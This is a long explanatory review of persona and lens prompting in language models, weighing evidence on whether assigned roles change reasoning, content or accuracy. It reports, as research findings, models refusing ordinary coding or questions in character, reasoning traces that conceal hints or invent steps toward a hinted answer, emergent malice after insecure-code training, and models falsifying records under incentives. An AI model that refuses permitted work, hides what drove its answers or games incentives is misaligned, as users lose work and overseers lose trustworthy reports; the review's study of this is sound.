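# Persona and lens prompting in language models: whether an assigned discipline or viewpoint changes reasoning or only style

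## Persona, lens and method prompts, and how a model takes them up

Persona prompting is the practice of telling a language model who to be before giving it a task, with instructions such as "You are an expert in physics" or "Act as a cardiologist". A related kind of prompt asks for a viewpoint without assigning a character, as when a student requests the utilitarian case for a policy. People use these prompts when they review contracts, plan lessons or write code, mostly in the hope of a better answer. The instruction may change the answer's wording, its content (which considerations and methods it uses), its conclusion, or its accuracy (how often the answer is right). It can change one of these without changing the others, so an answer can take on a physicist's vocabulary and still contain the same mistake.

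Most experiments in this field assign job roles or social identities, and few assign academic disciplines. Applying a result about "You are a lawyer" to "from the standpoint of law" therefore assumes that models treat the two prompts alike.

### How a line at the top reaches the rest of the answer

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each about four characters long. At every step the model computes, from all the text so far, a probability for each token that could come next. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, the words "The dog jumped over the" give "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Write $c$ for the instruction, $x$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer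 is then

$$P(y \mid c, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid c, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The instruction $c$ appears in every factor, so it can affect the last word as directly as the first. It also works indirectly, because any early word it changes becomes input for all the later ones. Researchers call this dependence on earlier text conditioning. The formula does not guarantee a visible effect, and a change in wording may leave the answer the same. For example, a model told to play a pirate may begin with "Arr" and still give the product of 347 and 28 as 9,716. Because of the randomness, two runs of the same prompt can also differ, so comparing one answer with the role to one without it gives poor evidence of the role's effect.

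Developers usually put a role in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. OpenAI's models prioritize these instructions over what the user types, according to OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*. Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, has no separate slot for a system prompt, and the experiments in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) put the persona text at the start of the user's message.

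Many current models also write out their reasoning before the final answer. This reasoning trace depends on the role, and the answer depends on the trace, so a role could change how the model reaches its answer. Experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### One request in three forms

A persona prompt assigns the model an identity. A lens prompt has the model approach the question from a named discipline, theory or viewpoint, with or without a character. A method prompt lists the steps to follow without naming a role or viewpoint. Experimenters compare each type with a no-persona baseline, in which the same model does the same task without the persona or lens.

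| Form | The request |
|---|---|
| No-persona baseline | Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre at rush hour? |
| Persona prompt | You are an expert in economics. Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre at rush hour? |
| Lens prompt | From the standpoint of economics, should a city charge drivers to enter its centre at rush hour? |
| Method prompt | List who gains and who loses if a city charges drivers to enter its centre at rush hour. Estimate each gain and loss, allow for drivers who change their route or hour of travel, and compare the totals. Then say whether the city should do it. |

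These three kinds of prompt overlap. "As an economist, tell me whether the city should charge drivers" names a person, but anyone who has studied economics will also take it to imply a method of weighing costs against benefits and asking how people respond to a price. An advantage of a method prompt is that a reader can check whether the model took each step. With a persona or lens prompt, the model has to work out what economists do.

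Real prompts tend to mix these forms, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an effect. One of OpenAI's sample prompts calls the model "a world class web developer" and then gives it four steps, starting with writing and refining an evaluation rubric. If the websites improve, the improvement may come entirely from the rubric.

The same problem affects a demonstration that was in the documentation of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in November 2025. Given a plain request to find risks in a software licence, Claude summarised three clauses and judged that the agreement "seems standard". In the role of General Counsel of a Fortune 500 company, it advised against signing. Wording, content and conclusion all changed. But the second prompt also included a request for a professional opinion and the detail that the software would run the company's core data infrastructure. Either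 addition could make a $500 cap on damages look alarming. The answers also disagree about the contract's terms. In the first, the customer keeps ownership of its modifications, while in the second the vendor gains joint ownership. The documentation has a placeholder instead of the contract, so readers can't tell which answer is right.

### Why people assign roles, and what vendors now advise

The best argument for a persona prompt is that it is short and people can write it without knowing the field. A patient who couldn't write a cardiologist's checklist can still ask the model to act as a cardiologist. In *Toward A Pattern Language for Persona-based Interactions with LLMs*, Schreiber, White and Schmidt say the model uses the role to choose what to produce and which details to focus on. One of their examples asks for a general practitioner, a cardiologist, an endocrinologist and a nutritionist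 at once. Another moves from marine biologist to climate scientist to data analyst as a project advances. They say the medical version improves accuracy, but they support this only with a sample dialogue, not a test. The medical prompt also states what each specialist should look for, so it is partly a method prompt.

Teachers use lenses for a different purpose, to show students how fields contrast. In *Using Generative AI to View Questions Through Different Academic Disciplines*, a post for Communications of the ACM, Ted Selker and Berry Billingsley describe the Discipline Wheel, a classroom graphic with ten disciplines around a space for one big question. The paper version was limited because most secondary school teachers know only their own subject well, but a language model can fill in the others. When asked what it means to be alive from a historical, a mathematical and a theological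 point of view, ChatGPT wrote about societal development, then about growth, decay and population dynamics, then about a gift from a higher power. Selker and Billingsley point to the differences in vocabulary, and the considerations differ too. This is weak evidence about reasoning, however, because the prompt asked for all three views in one reply, which effectively told the model to make them differ.

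Vendors have encouraged roles for years, but they claim less for them in their current guides than they did in older ones. Anthropic's change is the easiest to trace. The documentation with the licence example called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts" and listed "enhanced accuracy" first among its benefits. In the same month, the company published *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025), which describes heavy-handed role prompting as "often unnecessary". It suggests naming the perspective instead, for example by asking for a portfolio analysis that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth, without assigning the role of financial advisor. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide for its models up to Claude Fable 5.2, still has a short section on roles, but it says only that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone". The same guide credits worked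 examples with better accuracy, so the narrower claim for roles is probably deliberate.

OpenAI has gone back and forth on whether to recommend assigning a role. The template in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* opens with one or two sentences on the model's role, meaning its function and job. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reported this as the return of a device "once dismissed as outdated". Personality gets a separate block, which governs how the assistant sounds, and OpenAI warns developers against using it to make up for unclear goals. Two later guides, *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6.2*, contain no advice to assign a role. *Using GPT-5.6* describes even a label such as "friendly" as ambiguous and advises developers to describe the writing choices they want, which shifts the control of tone from persona to method.

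Google still teaches beginners to give the model a role. Grow with Google's *Prompting best practices* (2026) lists persona first among four ingredients of a good prompt and defines it as "the expertise you want AI to draw from", which treats persona as affecting content. For developers on its cloud service, Google treats step-by-step instructions as essential and a persona as optional, and it also mentions personas as a way to set tone.

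None of these guides backs its advice on roles with a measurement, though OpenAI does report that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests. The usual argument for expert roles is that correct methods tend to appear with expert speakers in the text that models learn from. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and found that the roles rarely raised accuracy.

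### The model as a performer of characters

A theory of what chat models are may explain why roles work as far as they do. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of which consists of people talking, arguing and scheming. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a Claude model that had only been pretrained. Given the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, the model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference. To predict text like that, it has to represent what David wants and what he knows. In post-training, developers then reward helpful and harmless replies, which produces the default assistant persona, the character a chat model shows when nobody has assigned another.

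*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chat model to an improvising actor. The model holds a distribution over characters that would fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one in advance, and each new line narrows that distribution. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) applies this idea to prompts, suggesting that a role instruction makes the model favour characters that suit the task. On that account, a character includes a style of thinking as well as a biography and a way of writing, so a role could in principle bring a method with it.

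Marks and colleagues add an account of what training does to the distribution. The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about who the assistant is. Hypotheses under which the assistant would have given that reply gain weight, and the others lose it. What remains is still a distribution, and the text that the model receives in use shifts it further. One can write this as

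$$P(y \mid c, x) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid c, x)\, P(y \mid k, c, x),$$

where $k$ runs over characters. A persona prompt acts first on $P(k \mid c, x)$, the choice of character. The other factor is the performance. *R²A* (2026), which presents a method for training personas into a model, uses much the same division under the names persona selection and persona realization. The two can fail separately. A model that receives the instruction to be a tax lawyer might settle on the kind of lawyer who appears in television drama, or it might settle on a competent one and then lack the tax law.

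If the theory holds, an assigned role should bring along more than the prompt mentions. The clearest evidence comes from a training experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and put the number of US states at 38. By the same logic, "as an economist" should bring in whatever accompanies economists in the training text, including their vocabulary, their interest in incentives, and their typical opinions on rent control. The theory does not predict how much of each will appear. If economists appeared in the training text mainly through newspaper quotations, the model could pick the right character but reproduce little more than their way of speaking.

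The theory also implies a limit on what personas can do, because a character cannot know more than the model that plays it. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which someone states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. An expert role can correct only the first kind of error, where the model has the knowledge but the current character doesn't use it. Even a baseline with no assigned persona uses the default assistant persona, which post-training has already pushed towards being knowledgeable, so few such errors should remain. That fits the result of Basil and colleagues, whose system prompt already described the model as "a very intelligent assistant".

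Two experiments suggest that a model given a professional role can stay close to its default persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, gave three open models 275 roles and used an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, to grade how fully each reply took on its role. With roles such as researcher, debugger or lawyer, the models typically accepted the job but still called themselves language models. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles in one sentence under various personas, then asked the same model, with no persona, whether it had written each summary. It said yes with a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries, about the same as for its own ordinary output, and 0.05 for the pirate's. A one-sentence summary leaves little room for a different line of reasoning,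 so this is better evidence about voice than about content. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model has changed character because the prompt told it to. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) likewise defines the persona a model expresses separately from the prompt that requests it.

The default character may also persist underneath an assigned one. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability exercise and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the version without post-training usually gave the two outcomes about even odds. The assistant's preferences can therefore affect text it writes in another voice, and it would be surprising if assigned roles were an exception. Since all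 the text in a session counts as evidence about who is speaking, the theory also allows for persona drift, in which the model moves away from its assigned or default persona as the session goes on.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that how much of a model's behaviour the theory covers is an open question. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Persona Selection Model* raised the more awkward problem that much of the evidence is explanation after the fact. Models that researchers trained to write insecure code became malicious in other ways, which the theory explains by the sort of person who plants security holes. But most insecure code comes from careless, well-meaning programmers, so the theory could have explained the opposite result too. A co-author replied that the training examples looked too egregious for carelessness, and that the bird names could hardly have pointed to the present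 day. The commenter partly conceded the point about the bird names, but not the one about the code. The objection is especially strong for assigned roles. Whether a physicist persona improved a model's answers, worsened them or had no effect, a defender of the theory could explain the result by supposing that the model had selected a different kind of physicist in each case.

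## What counts as a change in reasoning

A lens changes a model's reasoning if it changes which considerations or methods the model uses to reach an answer. New phrasing isn't enough, and neither is a new verdict, which the model may have reached by chance or by guessing what the user wanted to hear. A change in reasoning isn't necessarily an improvement, and accuracy can be used to test for improvement only where the right answer is known.

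### Wording, content, conclusion and accuracy

Suppose a model with no lens recommends charging drivers to enter the city centre because journeys would get shorter. With an economics lens, it might write that the charge "internalises an externality" and recommend it for the same reason, which changes only the wording. It might instead mention the burden on poorer commuters and still recommend the charge, which changes the content. Or it might list the same points as it did without the lens but weigh them differently and oppose the charge, which changes the conclusion.

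Accuracy is more closely tied to conclusions, because an answer can't go from wrong to right unless its conclusion changes. But conclusions can change without improving accuracy if as many answers become wrong as become right. Accuracy can also rise with little change in wording or content, as when a model follows the same method but makes one fewer arithmetic error.

Experiments have found most of these separations. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve coding tasks, with short biographies as system prompts. On Opus, a minimalist engineer's biography cut output length by 30%, and a thorough engineer's raised it by 16%. Neither improved the code, which passed 92% of the tests with no persona, 90% with the minimalist and 87% with the thorough engineer. The baseline was so high that the experiment could hardly have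 detected an improvement.

The content of a response can change while its conclusion stays the same. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios and asked each for a verdict and the ethical framework behind it. Turning on the models' thinking mode changed 1–9% of the verdicts, depending on the model, but 9–19% of the framework labels. Some of the change in labels is noise, since they also varied between identical calls on 4 to 22 of the scenarios. The labels are also the models' own descriptions of their reasons, and those descriptions may be wrong.

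Changing a prompt's wording can change a model's conclusions without changing its overall accuracy. The clearest example is *Prompting Science Report 1*, in which Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each for every version of the prompt. Accuracy on one question was 61 percentage points higher with "Please answer the following question" than with "I order you to answer the following question", and on another it was 63 points lower. Over the whole set the difference was negligible.

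A persona can even improve a model's answers while making the reasons it gives worse. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026), three models labelled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal and picked out the words that justified each label. Most demographic personas brought Mistral-Medium's labels closer to those of human annotators, but the words it picked generally matched theirs less well. The improvement in labels did not extend to Qwen3-32B, whose labels got worse with every persona. These personas were social identities, and assigning an academic discipline might have different effects.

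### The argument that a lens changes reasoning

The case for a real change has three premises:

1. The prompt affects the steps that the model writes before its answer.
2. Those steps help determine the answer.
3. A lens changes the substance of the steps as well as their vocabulary.

If all three hold, a lens can change how the model reaches its answer. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) gives the usual intuition, that a persona activates a more relevant part of the model's knowledge.

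The claim about the prompt follows from conditioning, but the size of the effect varies between models. Salomon and colleagues also tried the biography of a research librarian, which didn't mention coding. Opus began most of its replies by explaining that it wasn't a programmer, and 12 of its 60 replies contained no code. GPT-5.5 ignored the biography and wrote the code.

A claim that a lens changes the substance of reasoning needs checking for each lens. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, all three models wrote simpler traces as a person with no formal education than as a person with higher education, which is a difference in wording. On one post quoted in the paper, the personas also applied different standards and reached different labels, but the researchers chose that post to illustrate stereotypes, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

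The claim that the steps help determine the answer has attracted the most research, because people who monitor AI systems want to rely on it.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful when it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that traces often fail this standard. A common test is to plant a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Models usually chose the hinted answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It worked backward from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 so that its steps would lead to 4.

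When a model leaves an influence out of its written reasoning, this may be more a default than an inability to report it. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), eleven models acknowledged an influence on their answers about 21% of the time by default, and every time when the prompt told them to report it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In some settings, larger token budgets raised the rate at which models mentioned the hint to as much as 90%. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the written steps. An assigned lens could work the same way, which helps the case that it changes reasoning and not only style.

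With a lens, though, the opposite error is more likely, because the instruction is explicit and the trace will probably mention it whether or not it affects the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's viewpoint, such as a utilitarian or a deontological one. When an answer matched the viewpoint, the trace was more likely to record a decision to tailor it if the prompt had stated the viewpoint outright than if the model had to infer it from emails or notes. A trace that begins "As an economist, I should think about incentives" is therefore weak evidence that the lens changed the reasoning, since the model may have given the same answer without it.

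Changing a model's reasoning steps gives better evidence of whether its answer depends on them than reading them does. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct traces from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school-level maths, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The maths edits changed numbers or operators while the others changed text, but difficulty mattered more than the type of edit. Changing numbers in hard arithmetic problems led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time.

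A low figure here doesn't prove that the steps are useless. The model may have recomputed the altered step without writing it out. The test also altered only one step at a time, whereas a lens affects the whole trace.

Larger models show a similar split. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier in *Reasoning Theater* to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the trace. On questions that mostly needed recall, the classifier could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the classifier's accuracy rose as the text revealed more about the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55%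 with a negligible loss of performance. So if incentives first appear in the trace after the model has settled on an answer, they probably didn't influence it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) observes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A lens that changes the reasoning steps should therefore be most likely to change the answer on hard problems, and much less likely to do so on questions the model can answer from memory.

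Most of these tests use questions with a known answer. People often apply lenses to questions of policy or ethics, where the evidence is thinner and more mixed. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave small open models scenarios with an incentive to do something wrong, such as entering a false waiting time to earn a hospital a bonus. Two of them, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, sometimes took an action that they had judged wrong when asked about it as observers. Their choices moved closer to their own judgments when they reasoned about the stakes before choosing. In Madur's experiment, however, thinking mode changed few verdicts, though the test was weak for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged only 33 tokens of reasoning.

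### The argument that a lens changes only style

The opposing case also has three premises:

1. Naming a discipline gives the model no new knowledge.
2. The model already uses what it knows when it answers without a lens.
3. If the knowledge in use stays the same, only its expression can change.

Naming a discipline in a prompt adds almost no knowledge. The phrase "from the standpoint of economics" indicates which considerations the user wants, but it contains no economic facts or methods. Longer prompts often include facts or steps as well.

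A model does not always use what it knows. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The model recommended walking in all 20 runs, even though the car has to be at the car wash. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question was a strong hint, but it gave the model no new facts.

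Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 14 models on 100 situations of this kind in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They examined the activations of two models and could detect the unstated condition in both, though it didn't always affect the answer. *From Storage to Access* (2026) likewise cites earlier findings that direct questions underestimate what models can recall.

The gap also appears with moral considerations. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the prompts described a military crisis without mentioning civilians or ethics. In the most desperate scenario, Claude Opus used an average of 1.0 moral terms per response in Japanese and 0.2 in English. The researchers chose the moral terms after seeing the responses, and counting terms measures vocabulary more directly than reasoning. Still, the result suggests that a model can often fail to raise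 a consideration that is available to it.

A lens could still change content without improving the answers. Li and colleagues tried four prompts meant to bring out hidden conditions, for example by having the model list what the task required. Across ten models, the prompts raised average accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04 where the hidden condition applied. They also made the models apply the condition where it had been removed from the scenario, and accuracy on those versions was much lower. An economics lens might similarly bring up incentives whether or not they matter.

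The last premise fails even if the model uses everything it knows. Two people can agree on every fact about a congestion charge and disagree about the policy, because one cares most about the total benefit and the other about the poorest drivers. A lens could change how much weight the model gives each concern. The librarian persona is a cruder counterexample. Opus could write the code but sometimes didn't, which is more than a difference in style.

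The style-only argument therefore does not prove that lenses never change reasoning, and the argument for real change proves only that they can. Finding out whether a particular lens does requires an experiment, and four tests rule out the most common mistakes.

### Take out the vocabulary

One test is to rewrite the answers produced with and without the lens in plain language, removing the discipline's terms, and check whether they still differ. Ideally, the person or model comparing them doesn't know which answer had the lens. If the same considerations appear in both rewritten answers, the lens changed only the wording.

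*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a precedent for this. It trained classifiers to recognise which model had written a text, then had another model rewrite the texts. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into Chinese barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy. Summarising reduced it more, but the classifiers could still identify many of the sources, so some of the difference lay in the content. However, a classifier may pick up a trivial difference, such as the order of the points. Listing the considerations in each answer is slower but shows what has changed.

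ChatGPT's three answers on what it means to be alive, which Selker and Billingsley published for their Discipline Wheel, are short enough to test by hand. In plain words, they come to this:

| Lens | The answer without the discipline's vocabulary |
|---|---|
| Historical | People live at a particular time and among other people. What they build and how they treat each other affect how they survive and change. |
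| Mathematical | Living things grow, decline and die in patterns that people can measure and partly predict. |
| Theological | Someone greater gave us life for a reason. Living well means following that purpose and becoming better, and something may come after death. |

A reader could still match each answer to its discipline, so the lenses changed the content. But none of the answers uses its discipline's methods. The historical answer doesn't mention any events or sources, the mathematical one refers to "equations and models" without giving any, and the theological one doesn't interpret a text or name a tradition. This is partly because the prompt asked for only a couple of sentences on each. Even so, the answers show a change in topic more than three ways of reasoning.

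The example can't show a change in conclusion either, because one person could accept all three answers. It also lacks an answer to a prompt without a lens. Such a prompt might have produced some of the same points, in which case the lenses would have divided up the usual answer instead of adding to it.

### Separate the label from the method

A prompt such as "as an economist, list the costs and benefits" combines a label with a method. Comparing four versions of the prompt shows which part matters: neither, the label alone, the method alone, and both. If the label alone has the same effect as the method alone, it is probably working as shorthand for the method. If only the versions with the method change the conclusion, the label is unnecessary.

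Jo's car wash experiment has three of the four versions. The label was an expert advisor role. The method was STAR, an interview technique that has the model write down the situation, the task, the action and the result. Each cell gives the number of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly recommended driving:

| | Without STAR | With STAR |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 0 of 20 | not run |
| Expert advisor | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

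The role alone had no effect, but adding the STAR method made a large difference. The written steps seem to explain why. In all 17 successes, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the 3 failures, as getting the person there. Jo credits the gain to "STAR alone", but every prompt with STAR also included the role, so STAR may have needed the role to work that well. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require testing STAR without the role. The test also used only one question and one model, and the assigned role, "expert advisor", is not a discipline.

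### Hold length constant

A persona lengthens the prompt and often the answer. Longer answers have room for more considerations, and longer reasoning traces give the model more steps to work with. In Jo's experiment, the role raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, which Jo took to mean longer answers, but all of them were still wrong. Someone counting the points in each answer might have concluded that the role made the model more thorough.

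One control is to replace the persona with unrelated text of the same length. Li and colleagues used this control for the hidden conditions in their scenarios. Stating the condition raised Llama-4's accuracy by 0.29 more than a neutral sentence of similar length did. For Gemini 3 Pro the difference was only 0.02, so nearly any extra sentence would have helped about as much. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same idea to the reasoning itself. Thinking about the stakes had a larger effect than an unrelated task of equal length, so length doesn't explain that result.

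The filler has to be neutral, which is hard to achieve. Salomon and colleagues included the librarian persona as a control for length, but it had the largest effect of any persona on Opus, lowering the share of tests passed from 92% to 67%.

Experimenters can control for answer length by giving both prompts the same word limit. Results without the limit are also worth reporting, because a lens may work by making the model reason at greater length.

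### Compare with repeated runs

The difference between two prompts means little until it exceeds the difference between repeats of one prompt. For a yes-or-no question, let $p_0$ be the share of yes answers without the lens and $p_1$ the share with it, each from $n$ runs. The standard error, which measures how much the gap $p_1 - p_0$ would typically vary by chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

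In an invented example, a model answers the congestion charge question 100 times without a lens and says yes 60 times. It answers another 100 times with an economics lens and says yes 66 times. The gap is 0.06 and the standard error is about 0.07, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If the model had said yes 80 times with the lens, the gap would be 0.20 and the standard error about 0.06. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of more than three standard errors.

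The 66 yes answers don't rule out an effect from the lens. Within about two standard errors, they are compatible with anything from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 19. An experimenter would need about 500 runs of each prompt for a gap of 6 points to reach two standard errors.

Running one question more times also gives no information about other questions. If Meincke and colleagues had tested only one question, they could have reported that politeness raises accuracy by 61 points or lowers it by 63, depending on the question. Both differences were far too large to be chance, but they disappeared in the average across questions. Testing a general claim about economics lenses therefore requires many questions as well as many runs.

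A yes-or-no count is inadequate for open-ended work. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) instead scores each task with and without its persona on expert depth, completed steps, unsupported details and instruction following.

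## Whether an expert role makes answers more accurate

An expert role usually makes little difference to accuracy on questions with known answers. Some experiments have found large gains, but most of these used older or smaller models, used prompts that contained more than a role, or reported only their best role. Nearly all the tests used job titles or labels such as "expert in physics", and none compared these with lens prompts.

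### The early gains

Much of the early evidence for expert roles came from tests of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested it on twelve sets of reasoning problems. Roles raised accuracy on ten sets and made almost no difference on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the role of a maths teacher raised accuracy from 53.5% to 63.8%. On a task that involves giving the last letters of several names, a teacher role raised it from 23.8% to 84.2%.

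The prompt had two rounds. In the first, the user told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher who always taught problems correctly, and the model replied in character. The researchers sampled several replies, picked one and put this exchange before every question. Accuracy on AQuA was 57.1% with the plain instruction "you are a math teacher" and 60.2% with the fuller description. Adding a reply from the model raised accuracy to 61.4%. With a version of the reply that had one more sentence, an invitation to explore the wonders of mathematics, it was 63.8%.

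It's hard to see what expertise that sentence adds. The scores for other roles raise the same doubt:

| Role given to GPT-3.5 | Accuracy on AQuA |
|---|---|
| Maths teacher | 63.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% |
| Police officer | 59.8% |
| Farmer | 59.8% |
| Doctor | 56.3% |
| Writer | 55.5% |
| No role | 53.5% |
| Careless student | 51.6% |
| Maths novice | 45.3% |

The farmer role achieved more than half of the teacher role's gain. The teacher role beat it by ten of the 254 questions in AQuA's test set, which is less than one standard error. The table gives better evidence that an incompetent role lowers accuracy than that a competent one raises it.

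Kong and colleagues think the role works by prompting the model to reason step by step. That fits the letters puzzle, where GPT-3.5 normally gave an answer with no working but went through the names one at a time in the teacher role. However, the phrase "Let's think step by step", with no role, also raised accuracy on that puzzle to 53.2%, and beat the role on two other puzzles. Some of the roles also included a method. In a game where players swap objects, for example, the prompt made the model a "recorder" who would record the whole process.

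The explanation fits AQuA less well, because GPT-3.5 already wrote out its steps on that benchmark and the step-by-step phrase added only 0.4 points. The role may have improved the quality of the steps. In one sample problem, the model without a role added 3 inches to a height of 4 feet and got 7 inches, while the model given the maths teacher role converted the feet to inches first. A newer model that converts the feet without a role would not benefit from the role on such a problem.

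### Larger tests with no gain

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend. They used 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers subjects from law to physics, and nine open models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. No role did significantly better than the bare question, and some did worse. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 showed no significant effect from any of the 162 roles. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

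Accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher when the role matched the subject of the question, such as a lawyer for a law question, than when the role came from another field. Telling the model whom it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer") worked slightly better than assigning it the role.

One result looks more promising for roles. When Zheng and colleagues picked the best of the 162 roles separately for each question, accuracy rose significantly. That might mean that every question has its ideal expert. But it might also be luck, because 162 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a correct one. If each of $m$ roles had an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be

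$$1 - (1 - p)^m.$$

If ten roles each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time. Real roles tend to agree with one another, so luck raises the score by less than this, but it still raises it. A fairer test is to pick the role before seeing the answer. The researchers trained one classifier to recognise a question's field, which it did with 78% accuracy, and others to predict the best role directly. Most of their selection methods did only slightly better than choosing a role at random, and on Qwen they did worse.

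*Playing Pretend*, by Basil and colleagues, used harder questions and also found little benefit from expert roles. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions in one test and 300 similarly demanding ones in another, covering science, engineering and law. The models answered as an expert in the right field, an expert in a different field, a layperson or a child. Expert roles were mostly no better than having no persona, and the few gains were small and limited to particular models. Even assigning the role of a physics expert for physics questions made little difference.

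Unsuitable roles had clearer effects. A toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Experts from the wrong field sometimes lowered it too, partly because the model refused to answer. In some cases it refused in more than 10 of 25 attempts, saying it lacked the expertise. The model presumably still had the knowledge, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it wouldn't write code as a librarian. A lens prompt without a character might avoid this problem, since the model would have no character's limits to imitate, but that needs testing.

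Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a model may answer a hard question correctly only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts. This could help explain why expert roles are thought to improve accuracy. Someone who gets a wrong answer, adds "You are a world-class physicist" and tries again will sometimes get the right answer by chance and naturally credit the role.

### What a persona should and shouldn't change

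An average gain near zero can hide several problems. A model might ignore its role, or respond both to the role and to details that shouldn't matter. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets three standards and a measure for each. Let $M(p, T)$ be the model's score on task $T$ with persona $p$, and $M(\varnothing, T)$ its score with no persona.

Expertise Advantage is the difference that an expert persona makes:

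$$\mathrm{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T).$$

An expert persona shouldn't make a model's answers less accurate, but it need not improve them, since a good model should be competent without one.

Robustness covers details with no bearing on the task, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". For a set $I_T$ of such personas, it is the worst result in the set:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(I_T, T) = \min_{p \in I_T} \mathrm{Adv}(p, T).$$

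Ideally this is zero, because a favourite colour shouldn't affect algebra.

Fidelity measures whether relevant attributes affect performance in the expected order, so that a graduate does better than someone who left school at eleven. It uses Kendall's rank correlation. If $C$ is the number of pairs of personas in the expected order and $D$ the number in the reverse order, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

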